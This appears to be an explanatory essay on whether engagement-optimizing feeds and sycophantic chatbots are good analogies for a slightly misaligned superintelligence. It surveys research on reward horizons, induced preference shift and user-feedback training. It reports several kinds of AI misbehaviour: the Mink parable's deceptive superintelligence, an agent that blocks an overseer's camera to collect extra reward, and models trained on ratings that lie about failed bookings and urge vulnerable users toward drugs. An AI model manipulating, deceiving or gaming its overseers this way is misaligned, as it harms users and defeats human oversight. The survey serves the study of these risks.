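# Where engagement and sycophancy stop being good analogies for a slightly misaligned superintelligence

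## The analogy, the outcome it points to, and four present protections

Engagement optimization means training or tuning a system to raise measured use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. Social media feeds are the familiar example. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Writers on AI risk often use both as small-scale analogies for a much larger failure, in which a superintelligence keeps humans alive but cares for them in a distorted way. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion.

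The comparison is easy to grasp because many people have used a feed that predicted their clicks very well and left them no better off, and they can picture a more powerful system doing the same. But four things limit the harm that feeds and chatbots do today. The systems plan little, users can leave, regulators and journalists step in, and people can usually see and undo what goes wrong. How much we can learn about a superintelligence from the analogy depends on which of those limits would still hold.

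### How a proxy comes apart from what people want

A proxy is a measurable signal that designers use in place of the thing they want. A video platform, for example, might count clicks because it cannot measure whether watching did viewers any good. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) explains how this substitution goes wrong. The paper is conceptual and draws its argument from earlier studies, with no new data.

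A click often means that the person wanted the item, as designers assume, but people also click on impulse. Lerman argues that impulse dominates the data because quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less between users. A model that learns to predict clicks therefore becomes especially good at predicting outrage, envy and fear. The platform ranks items by those predictions, so the feed fills with whatever provokes those reactions, and users' responses become the next round of training data.

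Better prediction does not help when the objective is wrong. Suppose a feed has one free slot and two candidate videos. A viewer has a 10% chance of clicking a cooking lesson, which he would be glad he watched, and a 30% chance of clicking a clip of a stranger's public humiliation, which he would regret. A model that maximizes clicks and predicts these odds perfectly will choose the humiliation clip, and more data about the viewer would not change the ranking. Lerman argues, against people who blame the harm on thin data or weak models, that improving predictions while the objective stays wrong may speed up the damage.

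The loop can distort results even without personal profiles. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, researchers asked participants to evaluate songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to get early downloads rose up the list, and their higher position drew more attention to them. The same songs ended up with very different popularity in identical settings, and their quality, measured in a control condition, poorly predicted which became popular.

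The paper's wider social claims are less secure than the mechanism. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes mental health problems. She also cites large field experiments in which altered feeds modestly reduced political polarization with little loss of engagement, so the proxy and the goal need not diverge as much as they do on today's platforms.

Sycophancy arises in a similar way. Developers cannot directly measure whether an answer served the user well, so they collect ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's account of an update it withdrew in April 2025, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals the company uses to shape its models. It attributes the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users can rate an answer within seconds, but the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear. Georgetown Law's *Tech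 Brief* describes the result as a model that exploits quirks in its human evaluators to look better without improving.

Engagement and sycophancy differ in two ways that matter later. A feed selects from things other people made, whereas a chatbot writes its flattery for one person, in reply to what that person just wrote. A developer with no interest in engagement can also end up with a sycophantic model, because training on ratings collected to make answers more helpful is enough to produce one. In both cases, the training signal comes from the user's immediate reaction.

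### The near miss

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering in the far future, calls the larger failure a "near miss". In an essay on his site Reducing Suffering, he uses the term for an AI whose goals come close to human values but miss in a way that makes the outcome very bad. The closeness itself causes the harm, unlike in safety engineering, where a near miss is an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have. Tomasik contrasts this AI with the "paperclip maximizer", a stock example of an AI whose goal has nothing to do with human concerns. A paperclip maximizer has no special reason to create beings like us, but an AI that has learned to care about minds in a slightly wrong way might create them in enormous numbers.

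Tomasik's first example, SignFlip, is deliberately crude. Engineers encode all human values in a function, V, and tell an AI to maximize it. Then a cosmic ray or a misplaced minus sign reverses the function, and the AI maximizes −V. A more precise specification of V lets the AI find V's lowest point more precisely. Tomasik hopes this scenario is unrealistic, and he notes that error-correcting memory and independent checks would guard against it.

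The possibility still troubles Tomasik because a reversal could add far more suffering than the intended values could prevent. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Eliminating that suffering would prevent a millionth of the maximum, while a reversal would add nearly the maximum. If the chance of reversal is greater than one in a million, values that oppose suffering do more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not commit to its conclusion.

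In the other example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it builds brains that suffer from severe mental illness. Tomasik expects the suffering to be far less dense here than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

MisconfiguredMinds is the example that resembles distorted care. Its AI is still trying to do what people asked, and the harm is a by-product, as it is with a feed or a flattering chatbot. The fit is loose, though, because MisconfiguredMinds concerns new minds that the AI creates, while distorted care concerns people who already exist. SignFlip has no real counterpart among consumer products, because a feed with its sign reversed would pick the videos its viewers were least willing to watch, and they would soon stop using it.

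Tomasik also gives a more general definition, which today's products do not clearly meet. A near-miss catastrophe happens when one agent tries to convey a goal to another and a slight distortion makes the outcome worse than if the first had conveyed nothing. His real-world example is the Buddhist custom of releasing doomed animals. Buyers' compassion has created a trade in which hunters trap birds, sell them to be set free, and then catch them again. A chatbot that flatters someone into giving up needed medication would meet this definition, but one that adds unearned praise to a sound answer would not, because the user is still better off than with no answer.

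Tomasik also does not claim that near misses are the worst possible outcome. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid creating the most extreme agonies, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if doing so were useful. Many near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience so badly that they created less of it, and therefore less suffering, than a well-aligned AI would. He thinks SignFlip and its more realistic relatives could still make near misses worse overall, even if those scenarios are very unlikely, but he says he has no firm opinion.

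### Caring about humans slightly wrongly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known recent case that superintelligence would end human life. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the book's website, they consider the hopeful possibility that an AI with millions of preferences might acquire one for "free people getting what they want" and devote a billionth of the universe's resources to it. That share would be plenty for humanity to live on.

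Yudkowsky and Soares answer that preferences interfere with one another. If they could, people who love nature would still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI with a preference for preserving humans would likewise want to make changes, and they doubt that we would like the results.

Their other reply is that the phrase has too many readings. An AI might grant anyone's wish, with no safeguards, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might separate people for their own safety, then grant them wishes that ruin the minds or lives of all but the most careful. It might govern by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however badly people had outgrown them. Or it might let humanity change while quietly steering the change toward its own odd preferences. This last possibility is closest to the worry that recommender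 systems cause preference shift, a change in what users want caused by the system serving them.

The authors say of these scenarios, "They aren't predictions." They expect that events will never start down this path, because the AI will not care about humans in any such way. The list is meant to show how narrow the target is, and it does that fairly well. But the number of ways to miss is not enough to estimate how likely a trained system is to miss. That would require knowing how training selects among the readings, which the list doesn't show.

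Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody has to write down every human value, because an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to achieve. They regard even this as far beyond current methods. In practice, they give more weight to whether the AI would let humans modify it after they discover a mistake, and they expect that willingness to be hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable.

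### Mink, the chatbot that wanted to chat

The most explicit link between engagement and the fate of humans is a parable in the same book. Scott Alexander retells it in his review on Astral Codex Ten. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to maximize how much users chat with it, and Mink later becomes a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares give the story four endings, each with a different gap between what the training rewarded and what Mink ends up wanting.

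| Version | What Mink ends up wanting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero complications | Engaged human users | Mink cages humans and forces them to chat day and night while expressing delight |
| One minor complication | Synthetic chat partners, which it prefers to real ones | Mink kills all humans and talks to AIs that it has built to be perfectly delighted |
| One modest complication | Odd inputs that trigger its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does | Mink spends eternity having AIs send it nonsense strings |
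| One big complication | Angry partners, for no reason that anyone could have foreseen | Mink seeks out anger where its training rewarded happy engagement |

The authors call the first version a stupid toy example and say reality would never be so simple. They expect many complications of various sizes. As support, they cite evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and got creatures that use contraception and join celibate orders. They model the nonsense strings on the opioid user and the angry partners on the peacock's useless tail.

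Humans certainly survive only in the version with zero complications, where Mink keeps them as a supply of conversation, which hardly counts as care. In the next version they are killed, and in the one after that, AIs have taken their place. Alexander does not say whether anyone survives in the last version. Anyone who cites Mink to illustrate a superintelligence that preserves humanity but looks after it badly is using a story that mostly points to extinction.

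The parable also combines two different faults. In the version with zero complications, the system wants what its makers rewarded, but they rewarded the wrong thing. This is the fault Lerman describes, with unlimited power added. In each of the other versions, the system wants something its makers never rewarded. Experience with recommenders is good evidence for the first fault but almost none for the second, because a feed ranks items by predicted engagement under a rule engineers wrote, and it has no separate goals that could diverge from that rule. Evidence for the second fault has to come from language models or from the comparison with evolution.

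### Two uses of the analogy

People use engagement and sycophancy to support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, about training, is that when developers reward a proxy, they get systems that pursue something other than what the developers intended. The second, about consequences, is that harm from a misaligned superintelligence would unfold the way it does with feeds and flattering chatbots, only on a larger scale.

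Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly use flattery to support the claim about training. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had fed. One woman had been managing her schizophrenia well until the chatbot persuaded her that the diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. These cases interest Yudkowsky and Soares because a model can explain why one should not encourage a delusion and then encourage it anyway, and because it kept doing so for months while its developers were trying to stop it. They deny that the cases are relevant as a small harm that might become a larger one, and they grant that chatbots have also done a good deal of good.

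They also concede that ChatGPT did not seem to be strategic about this behaviour. When it had a hedge fund manager under its influence, it did not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. They describe local behaviours that push in a bad direction and say they do not yet see a mature, consistent preference behind them.

How much these cases show about training is debatable. Yudkowsky and Soares sum up the underlying problem as not getting what you train for. OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 update suggests something closer to the opposite, that the company gave weight to quick approval and the model learned to win it. On that reading, sycophancy is like Lerman's feeds, where the system hit a badly chosen target. The two accounts may both be partly right, since ratings are one of several training signals and OpenAI did not want the outcome. But a better target should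 help a great deal if the target was the problem, whereas it would not fix a tendency to drift from any target.

The authors expected companies to reduce the problem with patches, and they said in advance that success would not change their view, because a patch hides a symptom and leaves its cause in place. They may be right, but this also means that improvement in chatbots would be little evidence against their view. The claim about training has to be tested by studying what models learn under controlled conditions.

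### Four protections

The limits on present harm matter mainly to the claim about consequences. Closing an app doesn't change what training put into the model, but whether people can and do close it greatly affects how bad the consequences are.

1. Today's systems plan little: they mostly respond to the next click or message and do not pursue a long campaign to win more of them. Formal theory about planning horizons, experiments that train models on user feedback, and observations of AI agents deployed in 2026 all test this.
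2. Users have exit, meaning that they can stop using a system and so end its effect on them. The test is in studies of whether people notice the harm and whether those who notice it leave.
3. Outside intervention is possible, since courts, regulators, legislators and journalists can force a correction although they neither run the system nor use it. Lawsuits, regulatory action and press coverage give a record of how quickly they manage it.
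4. Failures are visible and reversible, so that a company can recognise one and carry out a rollback, replacing the deployed model with an earlier version. The April 2025 update to GPT‑4o is the best-documented case.

The imagined futures look less like bigger versions of a social media feed when compared with this list, because each has already lost at least one protection. Mink's cages remove the option of exit. An AI that edits humans to its taste could also remove their inclination to object, leaving courts and newspapers with no complaint to act on. If values were frozen in the 2020s, everyone could see the failure but nobody could reverse it. If an AI steers what people want until it matches what the AI supplies, the failure is no longer visible because those people feel well served. Feeds and chatbots do not show how these protections would be lost.

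The protections are also weaker today than a list of them suggests. Lerman argues that people are not safe from a feed just because they know it is built to hold their attention. If so, their ability to leave is a less reliable protection than it seems.

The fourth protection, the system's lack of planning, partly supports the other three. Exit, outside intervention and rollback work as well as they do partly because nothing in the system is working against them. A recommender does not conceal its failures from reporters, though the company that runs it may. In Alexander's retelling, Mink hides its real preferences by telling its makers during training that it wants good chats with humans, then acts on those preferences once it is powerful enough. This deception requires a goal that reaches well beyond the current conversation.

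The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review that agrees with about half of the book, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for barely defending their assumption that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals. The reviewer says most of the intelligent disagreement with them is about this assumption. Many people instead picture something like a much better ChatGPT, superhuman at answering questions but with no goals beyond answering them. The reviewer does not find this very comforting, since companies are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently in the world.

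## Theory: what a short planning horizon prevents

How far ahead a system plans depends largely on which rewards its training counts. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error with numerical rewards, and the horizon is how far into the future training counts those rewards. Researchers call a recommender with a horizon of one period myopic. It learns only from whether the user clicks the item on the screen, and gets no credit for what the user does later. With a horizon of ten periods, training also credits each choice with the clicks in the following nine periods.

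A discount factor sets the limit more gradually. It is a number between 0 and 1, written γ, and training multiplies a reward by γ once for every period of delay. The total to maximize is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one period later. If γ is 0.9, a click ten periods away counts for about a third of a click today. If γ is 0, only the first term remains and the system is myopic.

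### When it pays to change the user

Suppose a feed shows a user one item per period and can choose balanced or provocative content. He clicks balanced content with probability 0.5 every period. Provocative content does worse at first, with a probability of 0.4 in each of the first two periods. By the third period it has shifted his taste, and from then on he clicks it with probability 0.8. A system that sticks to one kind of content can expect these totals:

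| Periods counted | Clicks on balanced content | Clicks on provocative content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 clicks for balanced content with 0.4 for provocative content and shows the balanced content. It makes the same comparison every period, so it never reaches the point where provocative content gets more clicks. A system that counts clicks over three or more periods does better by showing provocative content twice, losing a tenth of a click each time, because the user then clicks more.

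With an infinite horizon, the better choice depends on the discount factor γ. Balanced content is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and provocative content is worth 0.4 + 0.4γ + 0.8γ²/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives 0.5 for balanced content and 0.4 + 0.4γ² for provocative content, so provocative content is worth more when γ exceeds 0.5. The system can learn to choose it without any concept of taste, because it only has to learn through training that one sequence of items yields more reward than another.

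If the first figure is 0.55 instead of 0.4 and everything else stays the same, the myopic system compares 0.55 with 0.5 and shows provocative content. By the third period, the user's taste has shifted just as before. The feed and the user's behavior look exactly as they would under a ten-period planner. Myopia removes the incentive to change people for later gain, but a myopic system can still change them as a side effect.

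A short horizon therefore gives less protection when the harmful item is also the one that attracts people immediately. Lerman argues that impulsive reactions dominate click data, which suggests that this is often the case.

Even with the original figures, an accident can start the process. If a provocative item goes viral and fills the feed for two periods, the user's taste shifts. The myopic system then compares 0.8 with 0.5 and keeps serving provocative items. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a benign example of a similar route, a field experiment in which a platform temporarily boosted reminder videos for some late-night users. Users' responses could enter the data the platform learned from, and so affect its recommendations after the boost ended.

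### An incentive that a myopic learner ignores

The idea that a short horizon can hide an incentive without removing it goes back to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data a learning system receives caused by its own behaviour. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by predicting better, but it can also improve if its audience becomes easier to predict, because people's interests change or the less predictable people leave. Krueger and colleagues do not regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A good collision alarm also changes its own data, by preventing collisions.

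In their terms, an incentive is present whenever some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner would not adopt that behaviour more often than chance, however much capacity and training it had. In the click example, the incentive to gain extra clicks by shifting the user's taste is always present, but the one-period horizon hides it.

Two very simple tests check whether an incentive stays hidden. In one, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The system can therefore make a worse prediction now to reduce its later errors.

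The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next one. An agent that always defects averages minus half a point per round, and one that always cooperates averages zero. A myopic agent should still defect every time, which the researchers count as passing because they are testing whether it ever gives up reward now for reward later.

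Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune a system's settings. It runs many copies of a learner in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward did not change, and each learner was still myopic, yet large populations often failed the tests. A learner that happened to cooperate was already benefiting from its earlier cooperation when it was evaluated, so it was kept and copied.

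Setting the discount factor γ to zero does not guarantee that a system will behave myopically, even without an outer round of selection. The same paper also reports experiments with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, using γ = 0 and occasional random moves. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, and the algorithm credits the wrong move.

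The researchers simulated a news site to see what this might mean for a feed. Putting a topic at the top of the page raised users' interest in it, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how well the top story suited them. With population-based training, the recommenders learned to predict clicks faster, and users' interests drifted sooner and further. They had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection among recommenders made the drift worse.

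Only recommenders that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly caused the extra drift. Less accurate ones caused less drift with population-based training than without it. If that pattern is general, a weak system's good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave under the same training, because the weak system may have failed to find a strategy that the stronger one will find.

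Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It moves each learner between copies of the environment, so that a learner that invests in one copy has left before it can benefit. This reduced failures in the two simple tests to near the level of ordinary learning, but it did not work well on the simulated news site.

### How a company supplies the missing horizon

A company does something close to population-based training whenever it chooses between versions of a product. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to different versions and keeps the one that scores better on a chosen metric. If the metric is retention, the share of users still returning some weeks later, the company's choice depends on effects well beyond the horizon on which engineers trained any of the versions.

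The click example shows how this could work. Suppose a company tests two myopic recommenders under the original figures, where provocative content starts with a 0.4 chance of a click. One estimates the odds correctly and shows balanced content. The other has a flaw that makes it overestimate the odds for provocative content, so it shows that. After two periods the accurate recommender leads by 1.0 expected clicks to 0.8, but after ten the flawed one leads by 7.2 to 5.0. A company that waits ten periods before deciding will ship the flawed recommender and shift its users' tastes, even though neither system planned past the next click and nobody at the company had to think about tastes. A long test can therefore favor the same behavior as a long planning horizon.

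Companies do look this far ahead. According to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), platforms once optimized for clicks, views and likes, then turned to "long-term value", which they mostly measure as retention or sustained engagement.

The reward itself can also account for long-term behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes short-term prediction as common in the industry, but also recounts work at Spotify on listening journeys that unfold over months. That work includes a model that forecasts how strong a user's listening habit with an item will be. A recommender that picks the item with the best forecast makes a one-step choice, but the forecast covers months of expected behaviour.

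Selection by A/B test is crude, however. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, failure was less common with small populations and long intervals between rounds of selection, and a company that compares a few versions over several weeks has both. It is also unclear how much manipulation such testing has produced. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observed that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. They still thought that companies should take responsibility for this influence, because whoever chooses a recommender also chooses its effects on its users.

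### Measuring the shift in simulated users

Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to estimate those effects before deployment. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how preferences would develop under a different recommender. They tested this on simulated users, because checking the predictions requires knowing users' true preferences, which no platform can observe.

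Each simulated user's preference was a direction, and items closer to that direction engaged the user more. Users drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, as in an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable for some preferences than for others, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards the more predictable ones.

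A long-horizon recommender shifted users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender had the same effect, but much weaker. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users chose (higher is better) by three standards: users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a feed of random items.

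| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows the engagement a company would see, and the unpenalized long-horizon system scores highest of the four. But what its users ended up choosing had no value by the standards they started with.

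The penalty in the last two rows is the paper's proposed remedy. The paper treats users' initial and "natural" preferences as "safe shifts", meaning developments trusted not to be especially harmful, and trains the recommender to score well by those standards as well as on engagement. The long-horizon system gained more from this than the myopic one, since it could plan to keep users' preferences near what they would otherwise have been. Planning further ahead therefore made outcomes worse or better depending on the system's objective.

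The penalty reduces engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalized system gets less engagement than even the plain myopic one, so a company that selects by engagement would not choose it.

The remedy has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. A feed of random items only roughly approximates life without a recommender. The penalty also applies to good changes, such as acquiring a taste for something worthwhile, and a system that works to keep people as they are would be undesirable. The method assumes that its designers know how preferences lead to choices. When the researchers had to rely on their learned model of users, they ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one, scoring it 1.28 by users' initial preferences when the true figure was −0.08.

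They also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say that not every real setting will be like that. Other simulations' results also depend on their assumptions. According to Sparr's (2022) summary in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh found that a simple recommender learned to tamper with users' preferences in a simulation that assumed exposure to opposing views polarizes people.

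### Why no horizon is safe throughout

Later work has qualified the case for short horizons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose way of judging outcomes can change, partly because of what an AI does. Its main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, judged by his present standards. It gains 100 points for each later one, because by then he judges it as a believer. If the system scores each reaction by the standards Bob holds at the time, converting him produces a net gain from the third step on.

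They also prove a more general result. Suppose a person can be in one of two states, and the system can move him from the first to the second, but he cannot go back. If the average reward the system could earn in the second state is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best it could earn by leaving him alone, then with a long enough horizon every optimal strategy moves him. Any reward the system loses in moving him stops mattering, because a fixed loss averaged over a long enough future shrinks towards zero. The click example is one such case, with an average reward of 0.8 in the second state and 0.5 if the system leaves him alone.

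A short horizon can also create a problem that a longer one would remove. Suppose a user clicks an ordinary headline with probability 0.5 and a clickbait headline with probability 0.6, but the clickbait leaves him so disillusioned that he clicks everything afterwards with probability 0.3. A myopic system shows the clickbait because it is more likely to get the next click. A system that counts two periods shows ordinary headlines, because they get 1.0 expected clicks and starting with clickbait gets 0.9. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), avoiding clickbait was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons. Because retention tests measure later behaviour, they could favour a shift in taste, but they can also weed out content that makes people give up on the product.

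They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. They also compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system instead, including the person's initial judgement, his final judgement, and what all his possible selves would accept. Each one either rewards influence that people might object to or is so cautious that the system would often do best to do nothing.

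The result about long horizons depends heavily on assuming that a person cannot change back. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions that recover. A user who keeps following recommendations can settle between his original opinion and the one the system promotes, but a user who gradually cuts down his use drifts back to his original opinion. If real preferences behave like this, leaving a service prevents further harm and undoes some of the harm already done.

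The user's foresight matters too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who choose deliberately whether to open an item but impulsively how long to stay. They can steer an engagement-maximizing algorithm by refusing tempting items, which means giving up some enjoyment now. If a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes on average and a worthwhile one for five, the user has to refuse tempting items more than half the time before the algorithm gets more engagement by offering worthwhile ones. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can align the algorithm with their interests, while those who plan less far ahead end up aligned with the algorithm's objective. Even a small signal of displeasure that takes some effort, such as an extra click, makes the necessary horizon much shorter.

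### Flattery needs only one step

Sycophancy fits the version of the click example with 0.55, where the harmful choice also brings the immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make this point in *MONA* about a method they developed at Google DeepMind to stop AI agents from learning harmful plans. The method trains an agent on one step at a time. An overseer judges in advance how much each action is likely to help later, and this approval forms part of the reward so that the agent can still do useful long tasks.

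They prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present situation and reward, but not later ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to control them all. In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the task as soon as it sees a box go in, so the agent should get only one point. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera first and then push in both boxes. Blocking the camera earns nothing in itself, and the one-step agent did not learn to do it.

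One-step training also removes the reward for misleading an overseer or hiding a fault now to gain later. A system that plans ahead could weaken the other protections in either of these ways.

But Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot fix sycophancy. A flattering reply gets its good rating immediately, so there is no later reward to cut off. Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that people rate a chatbot's answer after they have read it, when it may already have changed their minds. If Bob rates the conspiracy theory only once he believes it, a chatbot with a horizon of one step is still rewarded for converting him. The short horizon of today's chatbots therefore explains why they do not run long campaigns to win approval, but it does not prevent flattery.

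Myopic training also doesn't guarantee how a model will use the abilities it acquires. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one word at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. A model that had acquired a stable character might pursue long-term goals that its training never directly rewarded. The later versions of Mink have this fault, and no choice of discount factor rules it out.

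Current models may also be unable to track changes in a user's preferences well enough to steer them deliberately. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested this tracking over months of conversation, and all 25 frontier models chose the preference that the user had since abandoned more often than random errors would explain. This weakness limits only deliberate steering, because a model can change a user's preferences by accident without tracking them.

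Developers have good reasons to lengthen horizons anyway. Farquhar and colleagues expect their method to reduce performance somewhat, because an agent trained to please a human overseer will not discover strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. They propose the method for far more capable systems, whose plans people could not check, and do not recommend it for present ones, where they consider the risks limited. Today's products are myopic mostly because of how companies happen to build them, and they will stay that way only as long as it is convenient or somebody insists on it.

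### Myopic designers and myopic systems

"Myopia" has recently acquired a second meaning, which points towards a different remedy. Denton and colleagues use "alignment myopia" to describe developers' habit of shaping chatbots with ratings of single replies and paying too little attention to how months of use affect people's skills, relationships and independence. The term refers to the designers' methods, not to whether the chatbot plans. Designers who are myopic in this sense could still build a system that plans years ahead, whereas Farquhar's overseers take a long view but train an agent that does not.

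Denton and colleagues want developers to account for long-term well-being. Whether this conflicts with keeping systems myopic depends on how developers use long-term outcomes in training. If they reward a model for how its users are doing six months later, they give it credit for everything that happens in between, including changes in what those users want or how they answer a well-being survey. If people instead study the long-term effects and use what they learn to judge individual replies, training can take those effects into account without rewarding the model for managing its users. Farquhar and colleagues found that the reward has to be kept strictly separate from the task's actual outcome. When they replaced an overseer's judgement with a score computed by running the task forward to its result, the agent went back to exploiting the reward, even though its own horizon was still a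 single step.

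## Training experiments: what models learn when rewarded by user feedback

Rewarding a chatbot for immediate approval is enough to teach it to flatter users. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether the same reward also teaches more harmful behavior. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to encourage drug use, lie about bookings and praise political violence. When only some users rewarded harmful advice, a model learned to give it mainly to those users.

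### A chatbot trained on its users' ratings

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations across four settings for Llama to respond to.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user struggling with drinking, gambling, violence or a similar problem describes a temptation | Encourage the user to give in |
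| Booking | The chatbot tries to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool always fails and the user cannot see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or skipping medication | Make the user more likely to do it, if doing it leads to better ratings later |
| Politics | A user's question reveals his political views | Agree strongly, even when the views are harmful |

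A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over each conversation. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, so a batch of 160 gave ten examples of each. Training made the model more likely to reply as it had in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the thumbs-down ones. The researchers then repeated the process with the updated model and a new batch.

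In all four settings, GPT‑4o-mini, which judged harm, found harmful conduct in a much larger share of conversations after training than before. On the most dangerous therapy topics, the share of harmful conversations with susceptible users reached 100 percent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers' post about the study, reports that the model's therapy conversations already rated about 2 on a five-point harm scale before training.

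Nobody had instructed the model to deceive. In one booking example, the tool's error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the trained model still said it had reserved the table. Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, so the result is not specific to Llama. The largest Gemma-2 model has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

### The vulnerable two percent

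At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user, which is unrealistic for a setting like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users gave high ratings when the chatbot endorsed whatever they were tempted to do, while the others preferred compassionate replies that also set limits. The chatbot could read notes about each user, similar to those a commercial chatbot's memory feature keeps. The notes on vulnerable users described traits such as trusting the therapist's advice without question.

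Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

In a run where 10 percent of users were vulnerable, a restaurant owner who was three days clean asked whether a little methamphetamine would get him through the week. The model received two versions of the notes about him, which differed only in his character traits. It urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as dependent, but offered to help him get through the week without it when they didn't.

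To see why training would favor this strategy, suppose that vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and sound advice 8.

| Strategy | Vulnerable users (2%) | Everyone else (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
| Encouragement for vulnerable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

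Targeting raises the average by only 0.08 points, but it adds four points to each conversation it affects, and the model learns from individual conversations. The researchers' post reports that the vulnerable users' share of the population barely affected how badly the model treated them. The post suggests that the absolute number of examples matters more, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5 percent of its training data. On a service with 100 million users, 2 percent is two million people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) also reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can change what a model tells everyone.

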